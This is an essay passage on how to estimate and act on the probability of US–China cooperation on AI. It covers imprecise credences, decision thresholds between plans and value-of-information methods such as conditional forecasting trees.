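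People who refuse to give a number still have to act. A foundation that spends its whole budget on treaty research acts as if the chance of a treaty were above some level, and if it won't say what level, nobody can check its reasoning. Calling a treaty "unlikely" doesn't help much, since one reader will take it to mean 2% and another 30%.

The obvious compromise is to give a range of probabilities instead of a single number, which philosophers call having an imprecise credence. James Joyce and other philosophers argue that a belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it. No evidence distinguishes a 9% chance of cooperation from an 11% chance. The width of a range also shows whether an estimate of about 10% is well supported or a guess.

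Adam Elga objected in 2010 that imprecise credences let people turn down free money. His argument can be adapted to someone who puts the chance of an agreement at 3–20%. One bet wins 100 if there is an agreement and loses 10 if there isn't. Another loses 95 if there is an agreement and wins 15 if there isn't. Together they win 5 whatever happens. But the first bet looks bad at 3% and the second looks bad at 20%, so the person may refuse both. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one.

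Defenders of probability ranges can reply that a person who knows both bets are coming should take both. That is a good reply when people plan ahead, but governments often face choices one at a time. A ministry might refuse to prepare for a treaty because one is too unlikely, then refuse to prepare for a race because a treaty might still happen, which would leave it unprepared for either outcome.

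It seems best to publish a range of probabilities for a precisely defined event, because a range shows how much is unknown. Decision-makers can then check whether their best choice changes across the range. If it doesn't, they can act without first settling on a single number.

### When the number matters

Some choices hardly depend on the starting probability. Suppose that preparation, such as building a computer that both sides' inspectors can trust, raises the chance of an agreement by one percentage point, and that an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten points. The preparation then cuts the risk by 1% × 10 points, or 0.1 points, whether the chance of an agreement rises from 2% to 3% or from 50% to 51%. If eight billion lives are at stake, that is equivalent to saving up to eight million. The net benefit is this minus the cost of the preparation and any harm the agreement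 would do, for example by delaying medicines or entrenching a bad regime.

The one-point gain from preparation may depend on the starting probability. If preparation instead multiplies the odds of an agreement by 1.1, it adds 0.1 percentage points to a 1% chance, 0.9 to a 10% chance, and 2.4 to a 50% chance. Someone who thinks agreement is almost impossible should therefore ask whether preparation could add a whole point.

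A sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study similarly thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. This is reasonable for measures that require little sacrifice, such as testing verification methods, but much less so for a halt lasting decades.

The level of the probability matters when a plan is useful in only one kind of future. Suppose one plan is worth *a* if rivals cooperate, another is worth *b* if they don't, and each is worth nothing otherwise. If the probability of cooperation is *p*, the first plan has an expected value of *pa* and the second (1 − *p*)*b*, so the first is better when *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 10 and *b* is 2, the threshold is about 17%.

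Training treaty inspectors roughly fits the first kind of plan, and helping a single company be safer in a race roughly fits the second. Of the two published ranges for *AI 2040*'s Plan A, 3–15% is entirely on the side of the threshold that favours the second plan, while the top of 5–20% crosses it and favours the first.

Planners often have a better option that helps in both futures. Tracking chips would help inspectors under a treaty and help to enforce export controls without one. If it were worth 6 with cooperation and 1.5 without, it would be the best of the three options for any probability of cooperation between about 8% and 27%. That covers most of the disputed range, so a planner would not need to settle whether the chance was 10% or 20%. Splitting the money between the two specialised plans would not have this advantage if their returns were proportional to spending, because the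 mixture would never beat the better of the two.

A government also needs a different estimate than an outsider does. A charity can barely influence the chance of cooperation, so it can treat that chance as a fact about the world. But much of the chance depends on what the US government itself decides, so it makes little sense for American officials to rule out making China an offer on the grounds that America probably won't make one. They need to estimate how likely China is to accept a serious offer and keep its word.

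### Short-term questions worth asking

Gathering better information can be more useful than refining a guess. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method in *Conditional Trees* for finding questions whose answers would provide that information. A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome and works back to nearer events that would make it more or less likely. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about extinction caused by AI and turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast.

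A question has a high value of information if its answer is expected to change the forecast a lot. A question about a shocking event that will almost certainly not happen therefore scores badly. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This comparison is tentative, because the eight forecasters spent no more than a minute on many of their answers, but it suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which questions are worth asking. The institute has since put several of the best questions on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where anyone can forecast them.

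The same method could be applied to cooperation. The table uses invented numbers and starts from a 10% chance of extreme cooperation. The last column shows how much a planner would gain by knowing the answer before choosing between the two plans above, worth 10 with cooperation and 2 without.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance | Cooperation if it happens | Cooperation if not | Average change in the forecast | Gain for the planner |
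|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US–China AI dialogue meets again | 90% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.9 points | 0 |
| Each country's inspectors visit one of the other's frontier data centres | 10% | 46% | 6% | 7.2 points | 0.35 |
| The two countries sign a full halt | 0.5% | 90% | 9.6% | 0.8 points | 0.04 |

Another meeting would be a poor indicator because it is expected anyway, and the forecast doesn't rise past 17% whether or not it happens. A signed halt would settle the matter but is too unlikely to be a useful indicator. The inspection is the best indicator because it has a real chance of happening and would change the plan if it did. Without knowing whether it will happen, the planner can expect 1.8, so a gain of 0.35 from knowing is an improvement of about a fifth. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues more broadly that even modest gains in information, over only one to five years,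 could be worth an enormous number of lives in expectation.

Several other questions about cooperation could be settled by the end of 2027.

| Question | What a yes would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Will both governments publish the same list of incidents that the AI channel covers? | They can agree on definitions | A list requires no restraint |
| Will Congress let a regulator delay the training of a frontier model? | The US will limit its own companies | The regulator may never use the power |
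| Will two rival developers stop pretraining for three months without an accident having forced them to? | Companies will accept real losses | They may have run short of chips or money |
| Will China require its leading developers to admit outside evaluators? | Chinese companies could be checked under a treaty | The evaluators may answer to the companies |

People will rank these differently. Someone who thinks China would accept an offer that the United States will never make should watch Congress, while someone with the opposite view should watch Chinese regulators. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that such people can compare their views by putting their own probabilities into the structure of the other person's reasoning and looking at the resulting estimate.

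McCaslin and colleagues did not require causal links in their trees, so an event could score well because it tends to accompany the outcome, even if it doesn't cause it. A visit to a data centre might raise the forecast to 46% because governments would allow one only if they were already serious about an agreement. If officials staged a visit just to look cooperative, it would still count as having happened, but the forecast should barely move.
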